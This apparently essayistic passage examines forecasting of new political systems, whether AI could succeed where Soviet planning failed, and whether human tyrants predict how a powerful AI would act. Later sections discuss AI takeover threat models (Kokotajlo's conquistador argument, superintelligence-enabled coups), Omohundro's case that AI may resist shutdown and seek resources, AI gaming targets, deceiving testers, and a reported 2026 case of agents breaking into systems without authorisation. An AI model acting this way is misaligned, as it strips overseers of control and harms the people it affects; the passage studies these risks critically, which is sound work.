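The three procedures that improved forecasts had more to work with than someone judging a new constitution would have:

| | Past cases available | Feedback | Time until the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured analogies | About two per forecast, from each expert's memory | None during the study | Short, since each question was about a single dispute or decision |
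| Forecasting tournaments | Varied, with 100 to 150 questions a year | Scores and rankings | Mostly less than a year |
| Transport budgets | 252 finished projects | The final cost of each project | Several years |
| A new political system | Few close matches, or none | Slow, and often disputed | Often decades |

Structured analogies worked with few cases and no feedback, so they are the closest to the political problem. But the outcomes they forecast were much simpler than political ones. Experts chose from a short list of ways a pay dispute or takeover might end, and each conflict had ended in one of them. The results of a new constitution are harder to reduce to such a list, because it might protect elections and weaken the courts, or work well for twenty years and then fail in a war.

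In 2009 Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist much more sympathetic to expert intuition, agreed that experts can develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and the experts have a chance to learn those patterns. To learn them, people need to find out when they are wrong. A volunteer in a forecasting tournament can see after a few months that "90 percent" should have been "70 percent". But someone who designs constitutions may see only one or two of them in use, and can usually blame a bad result on something else.

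Political forecasts also become less accurate over long horizons. Philip Tetlock, one of Chang's co-authors, had earlier collected forecasts from several hundred experts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Some things are easier to forecast over long periods because they change slowly. Most national borders stay where they are for decades, so a forecast that a border won't move is usually right. But a proposal to reorganise a country's government and economy aims to change many things at once, so assuming that things will stay much as they are is a poor starting point for predicting its effects.

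Forecasters could ask narrower questions about a new system. If an elected government began transferring firms to their workers, they could estimate the chance that within two years it would replace members of the electoral authority before their terms ended, or ignore a ruling of the highest court. Many elected governments have had the opportunity to do these things, so a researcher could calculate base rates. Forecasters would soon learn whether they were right, and the answers would also give early information about the mechanism a critic fears.

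Early answers can mislead, as Hirschman's did about Chilean inflation. Venezuela's opposition won a parliamentary election in December 2015, sixteen years after Chávez took office, but the government soon stripped the new parliament of most of its power.

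## Would an economy planned by AI fail as Soviet planning did?

No country has let AI plan its economy, but the Soviet Union planned its economy for about sixty years. The economy grew quickly for several decades and supported a large army and a space programme. But shoppers often couldn't find ordinary goods, factories wasted materials on products nobody wanted, and growth slowed sharply from the 1970s. Economists have explained these failures in several ways, and AI would help with some of the causes much more than others.

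### How Soviet planning worked

Gosplan, the main planning agency, used a method called material balances. For each important product, officials compared the expected supply with the amount its users would need. If factories needed more steel than the steelworks planned to make, officials could order more. But the steelworks then needed more coal, the mines needed more machinery, and building the machinery took more steel. Officials never finished working through these loops, and their superiors kept changing the targets during the year. They also sought only a plan whose parts fitted together, which might be far from the best plan available.

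According to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*, Gosplan drew up balances for 1,943 items in 1973, covering 70 percent of industrial production. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) says an annual plan included balances for fewer than 30,000 of about 12 million goods. Planners left out the others or lumped them into broad groups. A factory could therefore meet its target for "men's footwear" with casual shoes while labourers went without work boots.

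Explanations of the failure usually draw on five causes:

- **Computation.** Nobody could calculate a detailed plan for millions of goods.
- **Local knowledge.** Much of what planners needed to know never reached them, partly because people on the spot couldn't put it into words.
- **Misreporting.** Managers gained by hiding what their factories could do.
- **Bailouts.** Failing firms expected the state to rescue them.
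- **Unchecked power.** Nobody could stop rulers who pursued harmful aims.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Economists were arguing about the first two causes before the Soviet Union had a five-year plan. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) point out in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the planners were benevolent and already knew which consumer goods to make. The planners would still have to decide how to make those goods. A country can get electricity from a dam, which takes a lot of concrete, or from a coal plant, which takes a lot of miners. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and in a market economy prices provide one. Mises thought that machines and materials could have meaningful prices only if private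 owners bid for them. Counting hours of labour would not be enough, because two methods can take the same number of hours while one uses far more of a scarce metal.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself. It would lower the price of goods that piled up in warehouses and raise the price of goods that ran out. Managers of state firms would then choose the cheapest method at those prices, as private managers do. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, quotes the American economist Robert Heilbroner's recollection that people at the time thought Lange had decisively won. In a 1967 essay, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

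In his best-known reply, published in 1945, Friedrich Hayek thought Lange had misunderstood the problem, because even someone who could solve the equations would not know which numbers to put in them. A shipper knows which vessels are leaving half empty this week, and by next week that knowledge is useless. Prices let people act on such knowledge without explaining it to anyone. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

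In 1990 Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right after all, but the Soviet economy was a poor test of Lange's proposal. Soviet officials often left prices unchanged for years, even when shops were empty, and managers followed output targets instead of looking for the cheapest method. Shortages under prices that didn't respond to demand don't show whether a board that adjusted prices every week would have done better.

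### Can computers calculate the plan?

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan. A planner lists the available resources, the possible production methods and the goods wanted, and a program finds the combination that produces the most. The program also gives each resource a *shadow price*, which is how much more the plan would produce with one more unit of it. Shadow prices reflect the scarcity of materials, so they avoid Mises's objection to counting labour hours.

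Computers are now fast enough to use such methods on a very large scale. Dapprich and Greenwood report that in tests with a standard algorithm, computing time grew roughly with the cube of the number of products. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who has argued for computerised socialism with the economist Allin Cottrell since the 1990s, reports that computing time grows much more slowly with his own algorithm. Going from 30,000 products to 12 million would multiply computing time by 64 million with the standard algorithm, but only by about 630 with Cockshott's. In 2019 he projected that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes.

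That figure is an extrapolation from small test economies. Dapprich and Greenwood, who are sympathetic to the project, also concede that Dapprich's version of such a plan sets totals for whole sectors rather than instructions for each firm. But computing power has grown enormously since Gosplan's time, and even without AI it seems unlikely to be the main obstacle now.

Cockshott and Cottrell would have planners learn what people want from what they buy. Workers would receive tokens to spend on consumer goods, and planners would raise or lower each good's token price until demand matched supply. If the price then exceeded the production cost, planners would order more of the good. Boettke and colleagues object that the proposal has no mechanism to bring price and production cost together. But adjusting output seems to be such a mechanism, although it reacts to past demand and could go wrong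 when tastes change quickly.

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that large companies already show that planning works. Walmart's warehouses and stores don't trade with one another in a market. Central managers decided what each store would stock, and from 1987 a satellite network connected every store to headquarters. Phillips and Rozworski want planning on this scale under democratic control, and they blame many Soviet problems on authoritarian rule, which gave people reasons to pass on bad information.

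Walmart is good evidence that a central office can coordinate thousands of shops, but it plans with prices from outside the firm. It can compare suppliers' offers, see what its competitors charge, and close a store that loses money. Boettke and colleagues say socialists who generalise from such firms assume the best number of firms is one. In a market, a company that grows too large to manage well can lose business to smaller ones, but a planned economy with a single owner has no such check.

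### When local knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the most precise account of how AI could weaken Hayek's argument. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each café needs physical assets, such as ovens, and knowledge of local tastes in food. The managers decide how hard to work, which no contract can fully specify. Afterwards everyone shares the proceeds, and a manager who could earn money alone can claim a larger share.

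Suppose first that local knowledge cannot be transferred. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, the second café is worthless to it because it has nobody who knows how to run it. Owning the ovens therefore gives headquarters no more reason to invest. A manager who owns her ovens can run the café even if talks with headquarters break down, so she has more reason to learn what her customers want. Giving local managers control yields more in total, as Hayek would have expected.

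Now suppose that AI can record what the managers know and pass it to headquarters, which can then own the ovens and the knowledge together. Two numbers decide which arrangement gives managers more reason to make an effort:

- λ is the gain from coordination. If λ is 1.5, a manager's extra effort produces 1.5 times as much when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α is the share of a manager's marginal product, meaning the extra output from a little more effort, that the manager could achieve alone.

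Leaving out a part that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to:

central ownership: λ/6

local ownership: 1/6 + α/2

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could achieve a fifth of her marginal product alone, α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6, so coordination would have to raise the productivity of her effort by more than 60 percent. If she could achieve half of it alone, the threshold would be 2.5.

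This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership also gives headquarters more reason to invest, so it can be better even when λ is below the threshold.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add a limit on how much headquarters can process. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle half of them needs λ to be above about 2.4. If AI lets it handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

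They find some evidence of this kind of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s, for example, software at Mrs. Fields headquarters told its cookie shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest retail firms rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. But many things affect the size of firms, and all these companies competed in markets.

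The model describes who should own assets within an organisation, and nobody has tested it on a national economy. It also assumes that the parties choose the arrangement together and that transferred knowledge arrives complete and accurate, but Soviet managers had strong reasons to withhold or distort what they knew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, especially in rare situations with little data or where even a short delay matters.

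Hayek's followers doubt that the most important knowledge can be transferred at all. Boettke and colleagues argue that a computer can't use tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, but who couldn't list the cues she noticed. But the essay also mentions that the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars now exist. Their software learned from examples, without anyone putting the skill into words. Tacit knowledge is therefore less of a barrier than Boettke and colleagues suggest, though a model can learn only from what somebody has recorded. AI probably reduces the problem of local knowledge, but more in some industries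 than in others.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better data collection would not solve the planners' problem, because some of the knowledge they need arises only through competition. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), they call the market "a social learning process". Entrepreneurs guess what people will buy and how cheaply they can make it, and profits and losses show which guesses were right. On this view, a planner who abolished the market would have no data to collect, because nobody would be bidding for machines and materials.

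The Cosmos Institute essay illustrates this with the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people bought it. A planner studying past sales would have found little reason to make it.

Dapprich and Greenwood reply that engineers in a planned economy could also invent things, and could use shadow prices to see which materials were scarce. They admit that proposals like Cockshott's do not explain which institutions would encourage innovation. A planned economy could set aside money for experiments, but a single board choosing which ones to fund would probably turn down ideas that look foolish. A market has many separate budgets, so an inventor rejected by one investor can try another. An AI planner could copy this by giving thousands of teams money to spend as they liked. It would then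 be planning less, and someone would still have to decide which teams to stop funding.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that AI could solve the problem by prediction. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he argues that in 2005 no AI could have foreseen Taylor Swift's worldwide success. He attributes this to a lack of data rather than pure chance, since success like hers depends on a huge number of factors, including how people influence one another. In one of his main examples, described in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. By Sunstein's account, they did only slightly better than chance despite having years of detailed data.

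Those teams used older methods than today's, and the example is only partly relevant to planning. A planner needs to know roughly how many wedding rings to make, not which two people will fall in love. Totals are usually much easier to predict than individual lives, and Sunstein accepts that AI could sometimes give accurate ranges of probability. His argument is much stronger for new products, which have no past totals to extrapolate from. So AI could probably plan the supply of bread and electricity much better than Gosplan did, but its advantage would be much smaller in deciding what to invent.

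### Misreporting by managers

Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets, and they learned to meet them without producing what customers needed. When planners set the target for plate glass in square metres, factories made it too thin. In a popular story retold in P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*, nail factories made tiny nails if the target was a number of nails and enormous ones if it was a weight. Managers also asked for more materials than they needed and hoarded the surplus. Harrison (2009) concludes in *Forging Success* that false accounting was apparently widespread in some branches of the economy at some times, and that it commonly involved a conspiracy.

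AI could make outright fraud much harder by comparing a factory's reported output with its electricity use, deliveries and customer complaints. It could also write more detailed targets that specified the thickness of the glass.

An AI planner would have more difficulty finding out what a factory could have produced. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. If a factory with a target of 100 tractors produced 120, its manager could expect a target of at least 120 the next year, so it was safer to produce 102 and conceal the rest of the capacity. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Better monitoring could make it worse, because managers would expect planners to notice every improvement and demand it again. Planners could promise not to raise the target, but that would work only if managers believed them.

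AI planning would reduce misreporting but leave much of the motive for it. Replacing the managers with AI would remove the human wish for an easier target, but an AI system trained to meet a target can also meet it in ways that defeat its purpose, as the glass factories did. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) includes truthful reporting and the gaming of targets among the serious problems that comprehensive AI planning would still face.

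### Bailouts

Kornai used the term *soft budget constraint* for a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses. A manager who expects a rescue has little reason to save materials or turn down a bad investment. When most firms behave this way, they order as much as they can get, and shortages follow even if the plan was sound.

Hungary's experience suggests that this problem doesn't depend on central targets or poor computing. In 1968 the government stopped giving most firms compulsory output targets and told them to pursue profit. Officials still rescued firms that lost money, often by taking profits from successful ones. Governments in market economies also rescue firms, as they did with large banks in 2008, but a state that owns nearly every firm faces the temptation far more often.

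AI could help officials tell a badly run firm from an unlucky one, but it could not make them willing to close a factory that employs most of a town, especially one they had approved themselves. A government could let an AI system make the decision automatically but could still overrule the system when a closure became unpopular. AI therefore leaves the problem of bailouts mostly unchanged. A rule against bailouts would help if politicians couldn't easily break it, but a country could adopt such a rule with or without AI.

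### Rulers' aims

Some of the worst results of Soviet planning came from the planners' aims, not from miscalculation. In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu points out that Stalin had enough information before the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He used it to take as much grain as possible, so a better computer would have helped him find more.

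Someone would also have to set an AI planner's goals. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* quotes an economist's observation that in every AI task so far, people have specified in advance which outcomes matter. If the people who set the goals cannot be voted out, AI does not correct them, and it may increase their power by giving them detailed information about everyone.

### Chile's Cybersyn

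The Soviet Union never tested computerised planning on a national scale. In 1962 Victor Glushkov, a computer scientist, proposed a nationwide network to manage the economy. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, it would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the authorities refused to fund it.

Chile came closer to what supporters of AI planning have in mind. In 1971 Allende's elected government hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system called Cybersyn for the state's growing number of factories. The factories sent figures on production and supplies by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. If it found one, it alerted the factory first, and higher officials only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time. Chile still had competitive elections and many private firms, and Beer wanted factories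 to keep some independence. Cybersyn therefore lacked several features that made Soviet planning go wrong.

Its one well-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and officials used the telex network to find trucks still running and send them where supplies were short. An article from FEE, an American free-market organisation, mentions the instability and the coup that followed Chile's experiment, and says the lesson at first seemed to be that planning could not match the market.

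The strike and Cybersyn's collapse show little about the system. Pinochet's coup ended it in September 1973, when it was about two years old and still incomplete. By then Chile also faced hyperinflation, strikes and American economic pressure, which even a good planning system might not have survived. Using the network to move trucks during the strike showed that a communications network is useful in an emergency, but not that a computer can run an economy. Cybersyn mostly reported problems and did not calculate a national plan. It also didn't last long enough to show whether managers would learn to manipulate their figures, as Soviet managers did over decades.

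### Which parts of the Soviet record still apply?

Soviet shortages are weak evidence that an AI planner couldn't calculate a consistent plan or track what ordinary shoppers buy. They are much better evidence of what happens when managers' careers depend on meeting targets and one owner pays for every firm's mistakes. If a proposal keeps both arrangements, managers are likely to hide how much their firms can produce, and the owner is likely to rescue failing firms at great cost, even if the planners are elected and the computers are excellent. The famine is relevant to any proposal under which nobody could remove the people who set the planner's aims.

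An AI-planned economy could avoid the Soviet Union's worst failures and still do worse than a market economy. Firms can use AI too, and Boettke and colleagues argue that thousands of firms with similar computers would together always use more knowledge than one planning board. Their argument is hard to test because a trial of AI planning in one industry or one city could take its prices from the markets around it, as Walmart does. A country that planned everything could still look up foreign prices, but these would not show what was scarce at home.

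## Does the history of human rulers tell us how a powerful AI system would behave?

Stalin's government kept taking grain from Ukrainian peasants as they starved in the early 1930s. Stalin wanted the grain for the cities and for export, he believed that peasants were hiding more of it, and nobody could stop him. An AI system with supreme authority might be as hard to remove as Stalin without having any of his goals. His record is a warning about AI only if the causes of the famine would also be present under an AI ruler.

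Some lessons about rulers depend on human motives such as ambition, fear and love of family. Others depend on the ruler's situation or capabilities.

| Lesson from past rulers | What it rests on | Does it carry over to an AI ruler? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rulers give offices and money to their relatives | Motive | Only if training gave the system a similar attachment |
| Rulers kill possible rivals out of fear | Motive and situation | It might have rivals without fearing them |
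| Rulers act on false reports from officials who want to please them | Situation | Yes, if its information comes from people or machines that gain by pleasing it |
| Rulers fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying | Situation | Not if machines do their work |
| Nobody can correct a ruler whom nobody can remove | Situation | Yes |
| A small force can take over a much larger society | Capability | It depends on how far the system outmatches its opponents |

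### The ruler's situation

In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, a region near Moscow, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production within a year. Officials met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, so production collapsed the next year, and the party chief killed himself. Khrushchev ended up with less meat because people told him what he hoped to hear. An AI ruler could count cattle by satellite, but if it relied on other AI systems trained to meet targets, their reports might mislead it much as Soviet managers' reports misled planners.

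Rulers also depend on people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the special forces they counted on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A ruler with automated weapons would not need those soldiers, so the history of how autocracies fall is a poor guide to how long such a ruler would last. That history includes Geddes and colleagues' finding that half of autocracies lasted no more than 14 years.

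The problem of rulers who cannot be removed applies most easily to AI, because it does not depend on the ruler being human. If an AI system had a mistaken aim and nobody could overrule it, the mistake would last. This does not show how likely the mistake is.

### Would power corrupt an AI system?

Lord Acton, a nineteenth-century English historian, wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Econlib (2013) highlights his next sentence, "Great men are almost always bad men." Power may make people worse, but bad people may also be better at getting it. Similarly, competition between companies or states could favour ruthless AI systems, even if gaining power did not change them.

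In *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation of how power changes people. A young rebel may sincerely believe he would rule better than the corrupt old chiefs. Once he replaces them, he can have more children by taking the same privileges. People who honestly meant to reform the tribe but then behaved like the chiefs would have left more descendants than people who kept their word. Yudkowsky thought people could overcome this tendency.

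An AI system has no such ancestors, so it need not share the tendency. Yudkowsky made a related point in the same year about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether an alien would. Someone who expects an AI ruler to want palaces and statues of itself may be making the same mistake.

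Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation of corruption is hard to test, but the conclusion about AI doesn't depend heavily on it. If corruption comes from any trait unique to humans, we need a separate reason to expect it in a machine, and there are at least two possible reasons.

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including office emails, dictators' speeches and novels in which computers seize power. They may pick up human patterns of behaviour from this text even though they have no human genes. But the same text contains a great deal of kindness and restraint, and developers then train the models further to be helpful. Learning from people could therefore produce either good or bad behaviour, so researchers have to test a system to find out which patterns it has acquired.

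The other reason is that power is useful for many different goals. Omohundro (2008) argues that systems that behave roughly like rational economic agents will tend to protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from change, and acquire resources. A robot built to win at chess can't win if someone turns it off, and it may play better with more computers. So it could resist its owners without being ambitious or disliking them.

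This argument is about incentives, so it applies to AI more directly than Yudkowsky's story about chiefs does. But a system won't necessarily seize power just because power would help it achieve its goal. It might have a limited task that needs few resources, or it might prioritize obeying its operators over finishing the task. Omohundro allows for exceptions and expects careful design to make a difference.

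According to reports published in 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems without their developers' authorisation. These reports are direct evidence about AI behaviour and don't depend on any historical precedent.

### Humans who rule through obedient AI

If an AI system did exactly what its operators wanted, the rulers would still be human. Lessons about human motives would still fully apply to them, but their situation would be very different from that of past rulers.

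One argument is that superintelligence would end the balance of power that democracy relies on. Democracies survive partly because no one can do too much damage without other people's help. Suppose an American defence agency built the first superintelligence and the head of the project decided to seize power. If the president ordered the army to capture the data centres, the AI could defeat the army. If Congress ordered the agency to hand over the system, the agency could refuse. Democracy would then continue only if the head of the project allowed it to.

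Supporters of this argument accept that the outcome it predicts could be avoided. AI might improve slowly and spread widely, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the system might refuse orders that violated people's rights, as the special forces did in Moscow. But if it also refused to let anyone change how it handled such orders, its designers couldn't correct any mistakes they had made about what those rights were.

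Forethought, a research organisation, describes a similar danger on an international scale. It argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to match human abilities could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. It therefore sees an advantage in several democratic countries sharing control. In a deliberately simple model, each leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and this can happen only if all the leaders agree. With four leaders, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

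That calculation treats the leaders as independent, but political movements often spread across borders. Suppose that in half of all possible futures each leader has a 40 percent chance of wanting autocracy, and in the other half none of them does. Each leader's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that all four want it is 0.5 × 0.4⁴, or about 1.3 percent. This modest correlation makes the danger eight times larger than if the leaders were independent, though sharing control still helps a great deal.

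History supports one step in the argument about democracy, since rulers who need other people's cooperation can lose power when those people withdraw it. But history can't show that one AI project will become strong enough to do without everyone else. That depends on how quickly AI improves and competitors catch up, and no coup or revolution provides evidence about either.

### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

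Even if a person with an obedient superintelligence would be unstoppable, we would still have to predict what that person would do. In 2026 a writer on AI alignment argued that the result would probably be good, because past tyrants were cruel largely for practical reasons. They had rivals who might kill them, they needed other people's labour, and flatterers kept them ignorant. On this view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, immensely rich and well informed. The writer also claimed that most people wish others well when it requires little sacrifice, so such a ruler would treat people generously and might become a better person over the centuries.

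The writer put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, but admitted being very uncertain. Part of the argument is that giving many people AI systems that can invent new weapons might be more dangerous than giving one person control, although the writer would prefer to slow AI development down.

Geddes and colleagues' figures on personalist regimes offer some support for the claim that rulers who fear prison or death on losing office fight harder to keep it. But cruelty also creates enemies, so these rulers may have been in danger because of how they governed.

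Several of the worst cases don't fit the explanation well:

- King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. He never went there, and the people his agents mutilated and worked to death were no threat to him. The writer attributes these crimes to greed, which superintelligence would satisfy. But Leopold was already a king, and he spent much of the money on grand buildings. A desire for status may not have a limit that wealth can reach.
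- In the spring and summer of 1944, the German authorities deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, mostly to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered most of them on arrival. Germany was losing the war and badly needed trains and workers. Security and material gain cannot explain this nearly as well as the Nazis' beliefs about Jews can.
- Stalin had defeated his main rivals in the party by 1930, yet the mass executions came in 1937 and 1938. He may still have felt threatened, which suggests that being secure and feeling secure are different.

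Better information could correct some of these beliefs. For example, an honest AI adviser might have told Stalin that most of his supposed enemies were harmless. However, the ruler would decide whether the adviser stayed honest. The writer concedes that a ruler could ask for flattery but thinks strong-willed people would be ashamed to. Past rulers could have kept honest advisers too, but many dismissed or shot them.

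Psychologists have also studied people with small amounts of power. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a summary of this research, says that powerful people are more hypocritical when it serves their interests, especially if they feel secure. The experiments behind that claim, by Joris Lammers and colleagues, compared people who thought their power was legitimate with people who didn't. Someone can have a legitimate position and still be in danger of losing it, so the results don't necessarily contradict the idea that security improves people. We also can't infer much from a brief experiment with students or office workers about what a person would be like after a century of ruling the world.

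The argument is therefore right that a ruler with superintelligence would differ from past tyrants, but the record gives little reason to be 90 percent confident in the result. Even the writer puts the chance of a truly terrible person ending up in charge at 1 to 10 percent. People could at least hope to outlive past tyrants, and they would lose that hope if AI also kept the ruler alive.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

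In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputed the view that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He pointed to three expeditions from Spain and Portugal that had conquered far larger societies. This conquistador argument is about capability, so it applies whether an AI system acts for itself or for a human master.

| | Years | Force | Local help | Conquests |
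| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernán Cortés | 1519–1521 | About 500 soldiers at the start | Tens of thousands of soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs | The Aztec Empire |
| Francisco Pizarro | 1532–1533 | 168 men when he captured the emperor Atahualpa | Rival Inca factions and peoples whom the Incas had conquered | The centre of the Inca Empire |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1507–1515 | Roughly 500 to 2,000 men in each attack | Indian soldiers and local allies | The ports of Hormuz, Goa and Malacca |

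The Spanish and Portuguese invaders had better weapons, but not overwhelmingly better ones. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says their guns took about two minutes to reload and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Cortés lost hundreds of men in one night in 1520. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had spent decades conquering islands and ports.

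Kokotajlo argues that military takeover depends mainly on persuading people to obey you. A newcomer wins a battle, gains allies who expect it to keep winning, and uses them in the next battle. He estimates that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. An AI system might similarly begin by advising one human group against another and end up in control of the winners. It could do this with better propaganda, hacking and drones, without inventing a miraculous weapon.

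The figure of 98 percent shows that a few hundred Spaniards didn't defeat the Aztecs by themselves, and the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting. But this doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because the Spaniards still ended up ruling. They kept local nobles in place and collected tribute through them, so they didn't need enough people to govern the country directly.

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, objected that European diseases were the main cause. Smallpox killed many people in the Aztec capital before its fall. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had also killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease. He added that even if disease had destroyed 90 percent of an empire's strength, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one.

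They disagreed mainly about that calculation. Barnett thought that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses much more than 90 percent of its power, because nobody knows who is in command. This is plausible, but losses on that scale mostly came after the conquests. Repeated epidemics reduced the population of central Mexico by something like 90 percent over about a century, and Cortés took the capital after the first of them. Disease clearly helped both conquests in the Americas, but it can't explain the large native armies on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but he changed his mind after reading three histories of the conquests.

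Barnett also considered Afonso a weaker case because he took trading ports rather than whole civilisations. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso was still heavily outnumbered and that Malacca was a state in its own right. But holding a port from the sea is easier than governing an inland empire, especially for a country with strong ships. If Afonso is excluded, both remaining cases involve epidemics.

Kokotajlo also had to answer the charge of cherry-picking. He argued that three successes from one small region within a few decades could hardly be luck, and that the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas, so he hadn't ignored many similar attempts. He also said he had predicted a third case before he found Afonso. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that had wandered the Americas and starved, and said he didn't know the full answer for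 the rest of the world.

European conquerors had important failures. Afonso was wounded in a failed attack on Calicut in 1510 and could not take Aden in 1513. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for about three centuries. They had no emperor to capture and no single capital, which suggests that Pizarro succeeded partly because so much of the Inca state depended on one man. The three successes are also not fully independent, since Pizarro knew what Cortés had done and used a similar plan.

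A single case can refute the claim that a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined, and Cortés's probably does. The selection of cases therefore doesn't weaken Kokotajlo's main point, that an AI takeover is less implausible than some people think. Three cases can't show how often small forces succeed. They also can't show that an AI system would want to conquer anyone, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim that they prove anything about AI.

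Kokotajlo's explanation is also hard to apply to AI because he credits the conquistadors' skill to experience, and no AI system has experience of taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience, but the Spanish conquests can't confirm this, since nobody thinks the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. People today know about Cortés and have been arguing about AI takeover for years, whereas the Tlaxcalans had no way of knowing what Spain would do later. But human societies are still divided, so an AI system would have many possible allies.

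### Barnett's objection to analogies

In 2024 Barnett criticised AI analogies more generally. People have compared advanced AI to aliens, octopuses, viruses and a baby chimpanzee that may attack its owner when it grows up. Barnett asked why anyone should choose the chimpanzee over a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy and which usually turns out friendly. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-raised creature might be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that AI probably will be. Listeners can easily mistake this vivid picture for a model of how AI works.

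He accepted that analogies can explain an idea or convey how someone feels about a problem. He thought they could also be evidence if a researcher searched for every relevant case, including the reassuring ones, and worked out how often the outcome occurred. Otherwise he wanted people to argue directly about how AI systems are built and what they do.

Critics replied that nobody has a detailed model of future AI either. Barnett expected AI systems to fit into society as helpful workers and companions, because companies already train them that way and customers will want systems they can trust. He called this a simple extension of existing trends. But assuming that future systems will resemble present ones is also an inference from past cases, and his critics were right that it needs a defence.

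Barnett's objection has more force against some analogies than others. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't explain why a trained AI system would turn on its owners. Kokotajlo does give a mechanism, in which early victories attract allies, and others can argue about whether its conditions would hold for AI. The comparison with Google Maps, which some people find reassuring, fails by the same standard, because programmers wrote explicit instructions for Google Maps, while developers train an AI model and then must find out what it has learned.

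Freitas-Groff (2023) tried something closer to the systematic search that Barnett asked for. His starting estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined and interpreted the reference classes. Most of the classes did not support a probability above 50%. The highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the reference class problem remains, but readers can see how much the estimate depends on these choices.

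### A catalogue of disasters

The economist James Miller took nearly the opposite approach in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), which lists historical and biological precedents for thirteen risks from superintelligence. For the risk of a sudden takeover, he cites Cortés, the Norman conquest of England and the colonisation of Australia. For the risk that AI will learn to deceive its testers, he cites Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. His other examples include cancer, cuckoos, and fungi that control ants' behaviour.

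Miller says he looked for cases in which a similar pattern had already caused serious harm. Because he selected cases by their outcome, the length of his list doesn't show how likely any of these disasters is. He wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, and AI can make it easy to collect dozens of matching examples for almost any claim. Miller later agreed with a reader that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defences.

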